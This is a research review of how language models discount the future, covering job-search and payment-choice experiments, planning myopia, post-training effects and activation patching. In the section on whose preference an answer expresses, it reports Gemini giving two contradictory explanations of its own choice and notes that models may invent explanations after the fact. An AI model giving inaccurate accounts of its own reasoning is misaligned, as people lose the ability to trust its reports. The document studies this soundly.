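In one design, researchers ask a model to choose at random between options A and B, where A stands for an offensive phrase and B for a harmless one. The labels are neutral, so a model whose preferences cover only the next word has no reason to avoid A. Researchers use two versions of the prompt, only one of which requires the model to then repeat the phrase it chose. A stronger bias against A in that version would suggest that the model is choosing B to avoid producing the offensive phrase later. To rule out an ordinary preference for one letter, researchers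 would also have to swap the labels and test pairs in which both phrases are harmless or both are offensive.

Critics doubted that even a clear bias toward B would show that a model looks beyond the next word. If the prompt describes an assistant that never says anything offensive, B is the more likely next word, so a model that predicts only the next word will choose it. Fine-tuning can build in the same expectation without such a prompt. Another objection is that a search method that compares several possible continuations can remove short-sightedness within a sentence but would hardly change whether a model pursues goals over days. Because the tests are about text prediction, they give little information about how a model weighs a reward next month.

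### Short-sighted moves without a preference for the present

An agent can also ignore the future because it plans badly. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a board game where players try to place four pieces in a row on a 4 × 9 grid. An early win counts no more than a late one, so players have no reason to discount the future. The researchers used GPT-5 to list every move and reply considered in 9,696 written chains of reasoning from 14 models.

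They then asked which rule best predicted the chosen move. One of their rules scores a position like this:

V = (1 − γ) · (how good the position looks) + γ · (value after the best next move)

On the opponent's turn, "the best next move" means the opponent's best move. With γ at 1, only the positions at the end of the line of thought count, while at 0 the model judges each move by the board immediately afterwards. The best-fitting γ was close to zero for every model. When only one of the two extremes predicted the right move, it was the short-sighted rule (γ = 0) 1,236 times and the far-sighted rule (γ = 1) 512 times. Research on people playing the same game found the reverse.

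The researchers checked this by editing the reasoning of three models and letting them choose again. Removing everything about the chosen move changed the decision in 32% to 60% of cases. When the researchers put back only the paragraphs about the move and its immediate effects, the decision changed in less than 5% of cases. Restoring the deeper analysis as well lowered that rate by at most about 2 percentage points. The models wrote out what might happen several moves later but barely used it. The test is not conclusive, because a paragraph about the move itself can contain a verdict that the model reached by looking further ahead.

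A low fitted γ could mean that these models value only the result of their next move, but Chen, Li and colleagues consider other explanations. The models may be unable to carry values back through a long text, or they may rely on visible threats. They may also be right to give less weight to their own predictions, which become less reliable with every move. In that case, a low γ would reflect low confidence in those predictions, and the models could still value later outcomes.

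To isolate the effect of planning, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, kept the model (Llama 3.1 8B) and its goal fixed. The model answered questions by following links through a network of facts, with rewards that didn't shrink with delay. The researchers identified traps, meaning first steps that look promising but lead away from the answer, and then varied only the method for choosing a step.

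| Method | Fell into a trap at the first step | Reached the answer after a first mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Take the step that looks best now | 56% | 5% |
| Keep the eight best-looking partial paths | 72% | 11% |
| Look two steps ahead | 24% | 22% |
| Simulate whole paths and update earlier choices | 18% | 30% |

Keeping more paths made the first step worse because the model still ranked them by how good each step looked at the time. Forcing a correct first step removed the differences between the methods tested this way, and forcing a trap made them all fail. Looking ahead cut short-sighted choices by more than half, although the model's goal stayed the same. Someone inferring β from first steps would have concluded that the model had become more patient, when only its planning had changed.

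Wang and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning is itself a short-sighted way of choosing. Their experiment only partly supports this, because they programmed the basic method to take the step that looked best. A model that reasons freely might look further ahead. They also prove that a planner with limited lookahead can fail badly when rewards lie just beyond its reach, because it gives those rewards no weight, however large they are.

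Researchers could apply the same approach to the job search by giving a model the expected lifetime income from accepting each offer and from waiting, while leaving everything else unchanged. If its estimated β rose to about 1, the earlier low estimates came from poor planning. If it still accepted poor offers despite seeing both totals, a failure to calculate them could not be the reason, and a preference for the present would become a more plausible explanation.

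## What models say about their own horizon, and whether they act on it

A discount rate inferred from job offers or payments indirectly measures how far ahead an agent looks. Researchers can also ask the agent directly. Psychologists have done this with people, and their results show how much a stated horizon depends on the question.

### Asking how many generations should count

*Mapping prescriptive beliefs on seventh generation stewardship* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2025) asked 603 Americans how many future generations we should consider in collective decisions, defining a generation as everyone born within a 25-year period. Most people's answers averaged nine generations, or about 225 years. The roughly one-fifth of participants who had shown equally high concern for near and distant future people gave answers averaging 19 generations. When another sample answered the same question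 about government legislation, the corresponding averages were eight and 14.

These averages probably overstate the typical answer. In each group, the standard deviation was nearly twice the mean, so a few people must have given very large numbers. The answers also depended on the survey method. In two further surveys, people either rated their obligation to each of the next 100 generations, in blocks of five, or divided 100 points of moral concern among them. Concern fell almost to zero only after about 50 generations, or 1,250 years.

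The answers also have little to do with discount rates for money. At the human benchmark of k = 0.013 per day, a reward 225 years away keeps about 0.1% of its value. People can discount their own money steeply and still think society should plan centuries ahead, so a model's k doesn't indicate how many generations its answer would include.

No one appears to have published a study that asks a language model the same question. The closest is *Story Imprinting* (2026), which studies how AI assistants absorb traits from human characters they resemble. It includes open questions about longtermism, the view that improving the far future should be a leading moral priority. One gives the argument that institutions such as commissioners for future generations fit democratic traditions, and asks which position is closer to right. GPT-4.1 labels each answer as favouring the long term or the near term.

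The long-term label covers the belief that future people matter as much as present people and the belief that numerical estimates of extinction risk are informative. A model can therefore get this label even if its answers don't indicate how far ahead anyone should look. The label measures agreement with a philosophical movement, which can't be converted into years or generations.

The survey takes its name from a Haudenosaunee Confederacy principle that decision-makers should consider the seventh generation ahead. A model asked for a number may answer "seven" just because it has read about the principle. Doubling the length of a generation to 50 years would reveal this, because a model with a horizon in years should then halve its answer. Even a consistent answer would be a view about what humanity should do, which a model could hold without giving any weight to the future in its own decisions.

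### Whose preference an answer expresses

The question "Which option would you prefer?" is ambiguous because a model could answer as an AI assistant, on behalf of the user, or as a typical person whose choice it is predicting. Mazyaki and colleagues asked several models to explain their answers to the price list, which offers a choice between 20 cents in four weeks and a progressively smaller payment in one week. The table shows the range of k that fits each answer under the hyperbolic formula.

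| Model | First row where it waited | k per day | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 2 | below 0.003 | A small discount rate makes waiting worthwhile |
| Qwen3 | 5, then 4 when asked again | 0.006 to 0.013 | It simulated a plausible human decision |
| Gemini | 6 | 0.013 to 0.018 | A "personal valuation", then an illustration of typical human reasoning |
| DeepSeek | 7, then 5 when asked again | 0.018 to 0.024, then 0.009 to 0.013 | It estimated a common human switching point |

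Gemini gave two contradictory explanations for its choice. It first replied that it personally valued a 33% return over three weeks. When the researchers asked how it knew, it replied that it had no preferences and had constructed the answer to demonstrate an economic principle. DeepSeek replied that it had no sense of time and no use for money, and that a person could plausibly have given either of its answers.

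The DeepSeek answers at least fit this account, since they fall on either side of the human benchmark of 0.013. Grok's answer is within the range of questionnaire scores indicating patience that Rios-Sialer and colleagues found, and Grok was the only system to justify its choice with a discount-rate calculation. Because these are single conversations and a model can invent an explanation after the fact, the answers show only that different models may be answering different questions. Gemini and Qwen models also often declined to choose.

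The role named in the prompt also affects the models' choices. DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3-mini leaned toward waiting when told to act as an AI, but they may only have been playing a role, as they were when told to act as a finance minister.

*EconEvals* avoids some of the ambiguity by telling the model that it is "making a choice for a user". The user can have $100 now or a larger sum after one month, six months, one year or five years. In a separate check, the prompt gives the interest rate the user wants the model to apply. At a continuously compounded rate of 10%, for example, the model should wait five years for any sum above about $165. A model that passes this check can carry out someone else's time preference, so its answers without a stated rate show what it assumes about the time preference of a user who has stated none.

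That assumption could bias financial advice toward spending or saving. To separate a model's own preference from such assumptions, researchers could ask it to choose for itself, choose for a user and predict what a typical adult would choose. If its choices for itself always matched its predictions, even as the amounts and delays changed, those choices would probably be predictions too.

### Questionnaire and job search on one scale

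The questionnaire and the job search give discount rates in different units, but both convert to the share of value a reward keeps after a given delay.

| Measurement | After one day | After one week | After 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire, patient models (k = 0.0016) | 99.8% | 99% | 95% |
| Questionnaire, human benchmark (k = 0.013) | 98.7% | 92% | 72% |
| Job search, upper end of the averages (β = 0.8) | 80% | 21% | 0.1% |
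| Job search, lower end of the averages (β = 0.2) | 20% | 0.001% | practically nothing |

On this scale, models look much more patient than people in the questionnaire but far less patient in the job search. The two studies tested different models, though, which could explain part of the difference.

Google's Gemma 3 27B allows a closer comparison because Mazyaki and colleagues tested it on the price list and Cook and colleagues on the job search.

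| | Price list | Job search |
|---|---|---|
| At stake | 13 to 20 cents | lifetime income |
| Possible or estimated β per day | 0.977 to 0.998, depending on the row | 0.82 as job seeker, 0.58 as asset owner |
| Value left after three weeks | 62% to 95% | 1.5% as job seeker, 0.001% as asset owner |
| Pattern of answers | identical in every trial | a clear reservation wage in nearly every case |

The two results were bound to disagree because the price list cannot measure a daily β below about 0.977. A chooser with a β of 0.82 would value 20 cents paid three weeks later at 0.3 cents, so it would take the earlier payment in every row. If Gemma had done that, the list would have shown only that it was very impatient, not whether its β was 0.97 or 0.5.

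Gemma's price-list answer is also poor evidence of a preference, because it stayed the same even under instructions to favour the present or the future. Its job-search β may reflect miscalculation. The comparison therefore can't show that Gemma's choices contradict its stated preference.

The length of a round may also have had no effect on Gemma's choices. Cook and colleagues describe Gemma's estimated patience as closer than Phi 4's to what they would expect from people. But 0.82 is still extremely impatient as a daily factor, while it would be unremarkable as a yearly one. One could test whether the length matters by changing "day" to "year" throughout the prompt. In the earlier example, with a benefit of 20, offers spread evenly from 0 to 100 and no chance of the task ending, a worker who discounts at 10% a year should hold out for 98 if offers come daily but accept 69 if they come yearly.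 If a model accepted the same wage in both versions, converting its β into a daily discount rate would be meaningless.

No published study appears to have measured stated and revealed time preferences in the same model with matched stakes and delays. Rios-Sialer and colleagues list tasks with several turns as future work. A matched test could turn the job search into a one-off question with no uncertainty, such as a choice between a wage of 60 a day starting today and a wage of 20 today followed by 70 a day from tomorrow. A model with a β of 0.8 would be indifferent between the two, while one with a β of 0.998 would choose the second option if the later wage were above about 60.1.

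The same model would then do the ordinary job search, with the same benefit and similar wages. If its β was near 1 in the one-off question but 0.8 in the search, the difference would have to come from something in the search itself, such as the difficulty of judging future offers. If β was about 0.8 in both, a real preference for the present would be more plausible, provided the prompt didn't tell the model which total to maximise.

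### Discounting the future or failing to plan for it

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, built a model of behaviour that treats discounting and poor planning as separate causes of short-sighted choices. In their model, an agent values an action like this:

value = immediate gain + δ · (value of the best continuation)

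Here δ is the discount factor, and ω is the probability that the agent looks only one step ahead on a given decision. The researchers estimate both from the agent's choices, along with the weights it places on its own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment.

The two causes would produce different patterns. Suppose an action gives up some points now and brings 10 points three steps later. An agent with a δ of 0.8 values those 10 points at about 5 now, so it acts whenever it gives up fewer than 5. An agent that doesn't discount but plans ahead on only half of its decisions would act about half the time whenever it gives up fewer than 10. In the job search, this second agent would accept about half of the offers between the benefit and the best reservation wage. Intermittent planning doesn't fit Gemma's choices well, since Gemma usually switched cleanly from refusing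 to accepting, but it could explain some of Phi 4 Reasoning Plus's erratic choices.

Abels and colleagues gave language models 24 personas with different priorities and compared the models' answers on 15 standard preference tests with their behaviour in three games about contributing to a group, avoiding a shared loss and using a common resource. Preferences estimated from the tests did not consistently predict behaviour in the games. Estimates from one game helped predict choices in the others, so the models' behaviour had some regularity that the tests did not capture.

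This makes it less likely that language models behave at random in complex tasks. But the tests measured social and environmental preferences, so the finding is evidence of a gap in time preference only by analogy. The researchers also treat δ as part of how an agent makes decisions, whereas economists normally treat patience as a preference.

A model can also mention the future without giving it appropriate weight. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) examined the reasons models gave for their moves in a repeated game where any round could be the last. Gemini mentioned the time horizon in 94% of its explanations and OpenAI's model in 76%. OpenAI's model cooperated 91% of the time when it mentioned the horizon. In the run where the game had a 75% chance of ending after each round, it mentioned the horizon in only 30% of its explanations and always cooperated.

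A selfish player has little reason to cooperate in such a short game. In the textbook prisoner's dilemma, a player earns 3 points when both cooperate, 5 for defecting against a cooperator and 1 when both defect. Even a perfectly patient player, facing an opponent who responds to one defection by defecting forever, should cooperate only if the game has at least a 50% chance of continuing after each round. Here the chance was 25%. OpenAI's model may have been trained to cooperate, or it may have valued the other player's score. Its cooperation therefore isn't evidence of patience, although an observer who saw only its moves might think so.

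### How the answer format changes the gap

Several broader studies have compared what models endorse in general with what they choose in particular cases. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, wrote 23 general questions about principles such as fairness and risk, each with several concrete scenarios. They measured how far a model's choices departed from its general answer:

D = |P(principle in scenarios) − P(principle in general)|

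The general probability is an estimate from ten paraphrases of each question. A model that endorsed a principle in nine of the paraphrases but followed it in only half of the scenarios would score 0.4. The average score was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Some of these differences aren't contradictions. One general question asks whether people prioritise physical attractiveness over financial success when choosing partners. In the matching scenario, the model plays Peter, who earns 80,000 dollars a year, and chooses which of two women he likes. A model can consistently answer that most people value looks and that Peter prefers the higher earner. Researchers could easily mistake a similar difference in time preference for a contradiction if they asked a model whether people should save more and then asked it to choose for a user who needs money today.

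The answer format can also create or hide a gap between stated and revealed preferences. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in the abstract, then inferred a second ranking of the same values from the models' choices in 3,000 moral dilemmas. When models had to pick a side in both tasks, the correlation between the two rankings varied widely.

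Letting models answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the abstract questions raised the correlation, from about 0.2 to 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B. The models gave these neutral answers at least 48% of the time, and the researchers left the neutral answers out of the rankings, so only the stronger stated preferences remained. But when models could also give neutral answers to the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below. Many models then made too few definite choices for a reliable ranking, so a correlation near zero doesn't show that they act against their stated values.

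Nearly all the questions about delayed money described so far force a choice between sooner and later. A model that would otherwise answer "it depends on whether the user needs the money" may therefore appear impatient or patient. A neutral option would show how many models have a definite preference, and at which amounts. Researchers would also have to report how often models chose that option, because a discount rate calculated only from the remaining answers could look more stable than the model's behaviour as a whole.

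Reminding a model of its stated values does not reliably make it act on them. When Mahajan and colleagues put each model's own stated ranking into the prompt before the dilemmas, the correlation between that ranking and the model's choices often fell, and it fell consistently for Claude models.

### Choices with consequences for the model

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Revealed Preferences* that the choices Gu and colleagues call revealed preferences were hypothetical. The moral dilemmas in *Mind the Gap* were also hypothetical, so by the definitions used here, both studies compare two kinds of stated preference.

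Wang, Lobanova and colleagues had 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. In one experiment, a model chose between a batch of items and a batch twice as large. Some tasks were tedious, such as converting temperatures or sorting words, while others were creative, such as writing metaphors. For the same amount of text, models generally chose the smaller batch more often when the work was tedious than when it was creative, and this difference was larger in models with greater general capability.

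The models may have chosen the shorter list because a longer one leaves more room for mistakes, rather than because they dislike tedious work. Still, their choices had a consequence within the task. More capable models also chose more consistently, as Mazeika and colleagues had found for stated preferences, so that pattern isn't limited to hypothetical questions.

This approach could test time preference without money. A model might choose between sorting 20 words now and sorting 25 after five other tasks. If it were indifferent between the two, and the work's unpleasantness grew in proportion to the number of words, its discount factor would be 0.956 per task. Unlike a payment in ten years, the wait would actually happen. Two controls would be important. One would use the same number of words now and later, to detect a habit of doing requested work immediately. The other would use creative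 work, which a model that likes such work should want sooner.

It is much harder to show that a model cares about outcomes outside the conversation. In a 2026 experiment, seven models first chose between pairs of possible outcomes, which gave a ranking for each model. The models then wrote persuasive essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese passages. Each prompt presented the task as a competition in which a good result would bring about an outcome from the top or bottom third of the model's ranking. A panel of three language models compared the work.

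No model wrote reliably better when promised an outcome it had ranked highly, even saving 1,000 human lives. Telling the models to try harder improved their work in all four tasks, so they had room to improve. They also wrote worse when success would fund something plainly harmful, such as a bioweapon, so the promised outcome could affect their work.

The models may have recognised the prize as fictional. The researchers doubted this because harmful outcomes in the same kind of prompt did affect the writing, and because the models' written reasoning rarely expressed disbelief. But a model may avoid helping with a bioweapon even in an obviously fictional scenario, because training can make refusal a habit. So the result is stronger evidence about these prompts than about all possible goals.

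To measure time preference, researchers could promise a model a valued outcome either next week or next century and see how much the longer delay reduces its effort. This can produce a discount rate only if the promise affects the model's effort in the first place.

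## How post-training moves the measurements

Almost every model in these experiments had already gone through post-training when it was tested, so the models' answers combine what they learned from human text with what developers trained into them later. If a model's discount rate comes mostly from post-training, it could change with the next release.

### Four routes from training to a discount rate

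Much post-training rewards answers that human raters approve of. A model learns to wait if raters like prudent answers about money, but it may learn to take the first acceptable offer if they like problems settled quickly. Training for approval could therefore make a model more or less patient, but its answers should shift when the prompt suggests that someone is judging them. Cook and colleagues cite research in which GPT-4 described itself as more extroverted and emotionally stable in that situation. Researchers could test for a similar shift in time preferences by adding "an expert will grade your answer" to half of a set of questions about delayed payments.

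Training on mathematics may instead teach a model to calculate the return on waiting. If it then compares each offer with a 5% savings account, its k on the Kirby questionnaire should fall to the minimum of 0.00016. In the job search, where the prompt's stated goal is the highest lifetime income, its β should rise to 1. It should also make fewer errors on matched questions that involve no delay.

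Post-training also gives a model a persona. A model trained only to predict text continues a question about money roughly as a human writer would, while a chatbot answers as an assistant. In *Sparks of Rationality*, for example, Qwen3-4B had to choose between 20 and 30 dollars. In its written reasoning, it repeatedly considered answering "Indifferent" because an AI can't receive money, then picked the 30 dollars. Mazyaki and colleagues found that other models answered as they expected a typical human to. If the persona is responsible for the changes in measured preferences, post-training should change what a model chooses for itself much more than what it predicts a typical adult would choose.

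Post-training can also affect time preferences through the length of the training episode. When raters score single answers, training never rewards a model for giving something up now to gain more several steps later, but a reward at the end of a long task can reinforce useful early steps. Training on long tasks should therefore make a model more patient in tasks with many steps. It need not affect the choice between $55 today and $75 in 61 days, because either choice takes only one answer.

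### Does training for quick satisfaction make models impatient?

Cook and colleagues suspect that post-training teaches models to settle matters quickly. Users usually want a satisfactory answer at once, from limited information and without many follow-up questions, so training a model to please them should reward this habit. A model that has learned it might also accept an early job offer instead of searching further.

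The low discount factors in the job search fit this conjecture, but they could also come from a rule of thumb or poor calculation. The conjecture has more trouble explaining the differences between models. In the asset owner role, Mistral Small 3.1 had an average β of 0.18 and OLMo 2 had 0.96, although both are assistants. OLMo 2's figure is based on fewer usable cases, but a common pressure toward impatience should not leave a gap this large.

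The questionnaire results count against a broad version of the conjecture. Qwen3-8B, Gemini and Claude were all post-trained, yet their k was about an eighth of the human benchmark. They might have been even more patient without that training, but only a comparison with their base versions (the models before post-training) could show this.

A narrower hypothesis is that training makes models finish conversations quickly without changing how they value money received next month. This is consistent with the questionnaire results, but it doesn't explain the job-search results well, because each offer came in a separate prompt and refusing one did not prolong the conversation. In the marshmallow task, waiting did lead to another decision, yet Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite almost always waited when it was given no role to play, perhaps because it had learned the test's moral.

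Researchers could separate the two versions by varying the number of turns and the number of days independently. A model that prefers to finish in fewer turns should avoid ten more turns even if they represent only ten minutes, but be nearly indifferent to a year's wait that adds no turns.

### Base models and their chat versions

The most direct comparison comes from *CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024), which ran seven psychology experiments on 35 models. In its discounting task, Meta's base model LLaMA-2-70 looked short-sighted, while LLaMA-2-70-chat, the same model after conversational training and learning from human feedback, looked far-sighted. Cook and colleagues' conjecture predicts the opposite change.

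The task consists of 10 to 13 questions. Two series offer a choice between money now and a larger sum in a year, one starting at $500 and the other at $5,000. A third offers a choice between paying $500 now and paying more later. Each series adds up to 5 points to the score. Four more questions, worth 1 point each, test for inconsistencies, such as a preference that changes when both payments move a year later. Scores range from 0 for a subject that always chooses the delayed option to 19 for one that always chooses the sooner option.

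This score can't be converted into a discount rate, and "short-sighted" means something different here than on the Kirby questionnaire. Typical items offer a choice between 500 dollars now and 550 or 600 in a year, a return of 10% or 20%. A chooser with a k of 0.0016, which is very patient on the questionnaire, would want at least 792 dollars to wait a year, so it would take the 500 and look short-sighted in this task. LLaMA-2-70 could therefore have been more patient than the people in the 1999 study.

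The procedure also has weaknesses. Each model answered the questions once, at a temperature of zero, so the contrast between the two LLaMA versions is based on about a dozen answers from each. In the paper's example prompts about gains, the later sum rises after the model agrees to wait and falls after it refuses. A model that prefers 550 dollars later to 500 now will also prefer 600 later, so if the benchmark ran this way, some follow-up questions added no information. The scoring, as described, also treats delaying a payment as patient, although someone who discounts the future would rather pay later.

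Human feedback did not affect the other models uniformly. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 looked far-sighted, GPT-4 resembled people, and Google's text-bison looked short-sighted, although all three had learned from human feedback. Coda-Forno and colleagues concluded that such feedback makes models more human-like, because models trained with it were 11.7% closer to people on average across ten behavioural measures. That average could improve even if discounting became less human-like, and none of the five hypotheses they tested was about discounting.

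Two years later, *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) reached the opposite conclusion about human-likeness from a much larger comparison. It used transcripts of experiments with about 208,000 people and measured the probability each model gave to the answers people chose. Base models predicted these answers better than their post-trained versions in almost every direct comparison across the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families. The average difference was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models, but it grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

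The two findings are compatible because people vary, so a model can choose like the average person and still predict individual answers badly. The models also came from different generations, and the gap that Binz and colleagues found was close to zero in the older models.

Binz and colleagues suggest that training for correct reasoning overwrites the human habits and biases that base models learned. This is a version of the calculation route, and it could help explain why recent models discount so much less than people. But their averages cover many kinds of experiment, so they don't show whether post-training makes models more or less patient. Post-training also doesn't always make models less human-like. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on people's choices in such experiments, predicted people's behavior better even on tasks outside its training data.

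### Same size, different training

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also used the choice between 20,000 dollars in six months and a much larger sum in ten years to compare versions of Qwen3-4B that are the same size but had different post-training.

| Version | Chose the ten-year payment when there was no deadline |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning off | 99% |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning on | 97% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 96% |

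The versions had nearly the same default preference but handled deadlines differently. With a two-year deadline, the original with reasoning off kept its choice in 65% of cases when the options swapped places, whereas the Instruct version chose based on their order. The researchers suggest that specialised training replaced a gradual response to the deadline with something like a lookup table.

This is evidence that post-training can change how a model applies a deadline without changing its default choice. It is weaker evidence that patience stayed the same, because the later sums were so large that all three versions chose them close to 100% of the time, and a moderate change in k would not have shown up.

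### What written reasoning changes

Switching reasoning on can change how a model answers without changing its weights, so comparing one model with and without reasoning is cleaner than comparing two separate releases. Rios-Sialer and colleagues made this comparison in their item-by-item search on the Kirby questionnaire.

| Model and role | Written reasoning | Items with a switching point | Median k | Mean k |
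|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | no | 26 of 27 | 0.018 | 0.076 |
| Qwen3-4B | yes | 10 of 27 | 0.037 | 0.043 |
| Qwen3-8B | no | 8 of 27 | 0.057 | 0.084 |
| Qwen3-8B | yes | 12 of 27 | 0.046 | 0.086 |
| Qwen3-8B as a heroin user | no | 9 of 27 | 0.002 | 0.039 |
| Qwen3-8B as a heroin user | yes | 13 of 27 | 0.012 | 0.051 |

Reasoning made the 4B model more biased toward immediate money. Its mean k fell, which would suggest greater patience, but it fell only because the mean excludes the 17 items on which the model never switched.

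The reasoning contained little calculation. The 4B model repeated stock phrases about liquidity and immediate access, and it cited inflation as a reason to prefer 31 dollars today to 85 dollars in a week. In the role of a heroin user, it sometimes argued for the immediate payment and then chose the later one. On one item, it chose 47 dollars today over 924 dollars in 160 days, but it chose to wait when the later payment was 925 dollars, with almost the same reasoning both times.

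There is only weak evidence that reasoning makes the 8B model more patient in general. The researchers call the model "paradoxically patient" for its behavior when it reasoned in the heroin role. It chose the later payment on 22 of the 27 original items and wrote that waiting might help it stay focused on its recovery. A perfectly consistent chooser with the model's ordinary k of 0.0016 would wait on 18. Without the role, reasoning barely changed the model's mean k and slightly lowered its median, and both figures cover fewer than half of the items.

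The recovery story is better evidence for the persona route. The model seems to have replaced the impulsive drug user of the 1999 study with a patient who follows treatment. It could have learned this from human writing about recovery or from raters who preferred responsible answers.

*Sparks of Rationality* examined reasoning with a grid of offers instead of a search. The later sum was up to 85 dollars, most delays ran from one week to six months, and each choice appeared in both orders or in a random order. For each model, the researchers fitted this surface:

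P(wait) = 1/(1 + exp(−(b₀ + b_d·d + b_p·r)))

Here d is the delay in days and r is the premium, the percentage by which the later sum exceeds the sooner one. A longer delay should make waiting less likely and a larger premium should make it more likely, so b_d should be negative and b_p positive. Setting the chance of waiting to one half gives the premium at which the model is indifferent:

r = −(b₀ + b_d·d)/b_p

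When the sooner payment is available today, a hyperbolic chooser is indifferent at a premium of exactly k·d, so the line starts at zero and has slope k. At k = 0.0016, the premium is 5% for 30 days and 29% for 180 days. If a model instead required 20% plus 0.16% per day, each extra day would add the same amount, but the model would also require a fixed premium for waiting at all. The Kirby questionnaire would combine the fixed premium and the daily increase into one rate.

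Most of the fitted surfaces, including those of several reasoning models, lacked the expected shape. Qwen3-8B showed the expected shape most clearly, both with and without reasoning, but its indifference lines differed between the two modes. Reasoning therefore changed how Qwen3-8B discounted but wasn't necessary for it to make orderly choices. Qwen3-4B and the reasoning version of Olmo3-7B often responded to the premium per day inconsistently or more weakly than the Llama models did.

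In the same study, models that reasoned were more consistent in other ways. For example, their preferences ran in cycles less often, and their choices about risk came closer to maximising expected winnings. But their discounting often did not become more orderly, which suggests that better calculation does not explain all these choices. Similarly, the reasoning versions of Phi 4 did worse than the ordinary version in the job search.

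### What a small amount of fine-tuning can do

Researchers have more control when they fine-tune models than when they compare released ones, because they choose the training examples. *Empirical Characterization of Temporal Constraint Processing in LLMs* (2025) fine-tuned five small models on 200 examples to check, before recommending an action, whether there was still time to take it. Llama-3.1-8B improved from 25% to 62.5% correct and Qwen2.5-7B from 62.5% to 87.5%. Two other models gained 12.5 percentage points each, but Phi-3-mini lost 25.

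All these scores are multiples of 12.5%, which is consistent with a test of only eight scenarios. If so, the smallest gains amount to one more correct answer. The experiment also concerned deadlines rather than patience. At most, it suggests that a few hundred training examples can change how a model treats time, and that the same examples can help one model and harm another.

Researchers could test time preference itself by training two copies of a model on the same offers, one to take the earlier payment and the other to wait. If the copies then differed only in their answers about money, the training would have taught a narrow habit. If they also differed in the job search, or in choosing between sorting 20 words now and 25 later, it would have changed something more general. Researchers could also ask each copy to describe its own patience, without showing it any of its choices, to test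 whether its stated preference matches the trained one.

### Why released models can't isolate the cause

Unlike its base model, LLaMA-2-70-chat was trained on both example conversations and human feedback, and either step could have made it look far-sighted. Models from different companies also differ in size, training text and hidden instructions. Coda-Forno and colleagues accounted for some of these differences statistically, but had to rely on the best available knowledge for details that companies had not published.

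Post-training can also make a model more decisive without making it more patient. Suppose a base model and its chat version are both indifferent at a 16% premium for a 100-day wait. At a 40% premium, the base model might choose to wait 56% of the time and the chat model 92%.

### A test with successive checkpoints

A cleaner test would measure one open model at every checkpoint (a saved copy of its weights), from the base model through instruction tuning, training on human preferences and reinforcement learning for reasoning. Olmo is a good candidate because its developer, AllenAI, releases training code and checkpoints.

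Each version should be given the same offers, with delay and premium varied separately. The answer format should also be the same, and it has to work for a base model, which isn't trained to follow instructions. Every version could complete the sentence "I prefer option", as in CogBench, and the researchers could read the exact probability of each option, with the options presented in both orders. They should also test the later versions in their usual chat format. Since the weights would be the same, any change in patience between the two formats would come from the format or the persona it triggers. A separate run with written reasoning would show how reasoning affects the choices at each stage.

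A few controls would help distinguish the routes. To control for calculation, *EconEvals* includes a version of each question that states the interest rate to apply. For multi-step tasks, Abels and colleagues' behavioural model can estimate discounting separately from a tendency to repeat the last action and from occasional random choices.

| Route | Stage where the change should be largest | Expected pattern |
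|---|---|---|
| Approval | Training on human preferences | Answers shift when the prompt mentions a judge |
| Calculation | Reinforcement learning for reasoning | Fewer errors when the prompt states the interest rate |
| Persona | Instruction tuning | The model's own choices change, but its predictions for a typical adult don't |
| Episode length | Training on tasks with many steps | More patience within tasks, little change on dated payments |

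Comparing checkpoints would show when a measurement changed but not always why, because one training stage can combine several ingredients. To isolate the cause, researchers would have to train two branches from the same checkpoint and vary a single ingredient. To test Cook and colleagues' conjecture, for example, they could train one branch with raters who reward quick answers and the other with raters who reward asking for more information first. They would need several runs of each branch to show that any difference exceeds the ordinary variation between runs. If the first branch consistently accepted lower job offers while both branches calculated equally well, the result would directly support the conjecture.

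## Time horizon inside the network, and what happens when it is changed

A preference and a rule of thumb can produce the same answers, so the results of behavioural tests often fit several explanations. When a model's weights are public, researchers can also examine the calculation behind an answer and change it partway through.

### Reading, swapping and adding activations

A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers, called an activation vector, and passes it through a series of layers. Qwen3-4B has 36 layers, numbered 0 to 35, and each of its activation vectors has 2,560 numbers. Each layer adds to the vector in two steps. The attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP step then processes each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a score for each possible next token.

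A linear probe is a simple classifier that tries to read a property from these vectors. Researchers label texts as, say, short-term or long-term, record the vectors at one layer and fit a weight for each number:

score = w·h + b

Here h is the activation vector, w is the set of weights and b is a constant. A text is classified as long-term if its score is positive. If the probe labels new texts correctly, the layer contains information that separates the two kinds of text. But the model may never use that information, and the probe may have learned something that only correlates with the label. For example, if all the long-term texts are about strategy, the probe may be detecting strategy rather than time horizon.

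Activation patching tests whether an activation affects the answer. In one example from Rios-Sialer and colleagues, two prompts offer 20,000 dollars in six months or 500,000 dollars in ten years, and only one of them sets a deadline of eight months. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 takes the smaller sum with the deadline and the larger sum without it. The researchers ran the prompt without the deadline again, but replaced the activation at one layer with the one saved from the other run. They then measured how much of the original difference this restored:

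recovery = (patched − no deadline)/(deadline − no deadline)

Each term is the model's score for the smaller sum minus its score for the larger one. Replacing the vector as it entered layer 20 restored about 10% of the difference, and replacing it at layer 24 restored nearly all of it. The deadline therefore affected the choice somewhere between layers 20 and 24. Researchers can also make the reverse swap to see how much the wrong activation disrupts an answer. The two measures can disagree because a network may carry the same information along several routes.

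Patching every component separately takes a lot of computing, so researchers often use gradient attribution first. It estimates the effects of all components at once by measuring how sensitive the output is to small changes in each.

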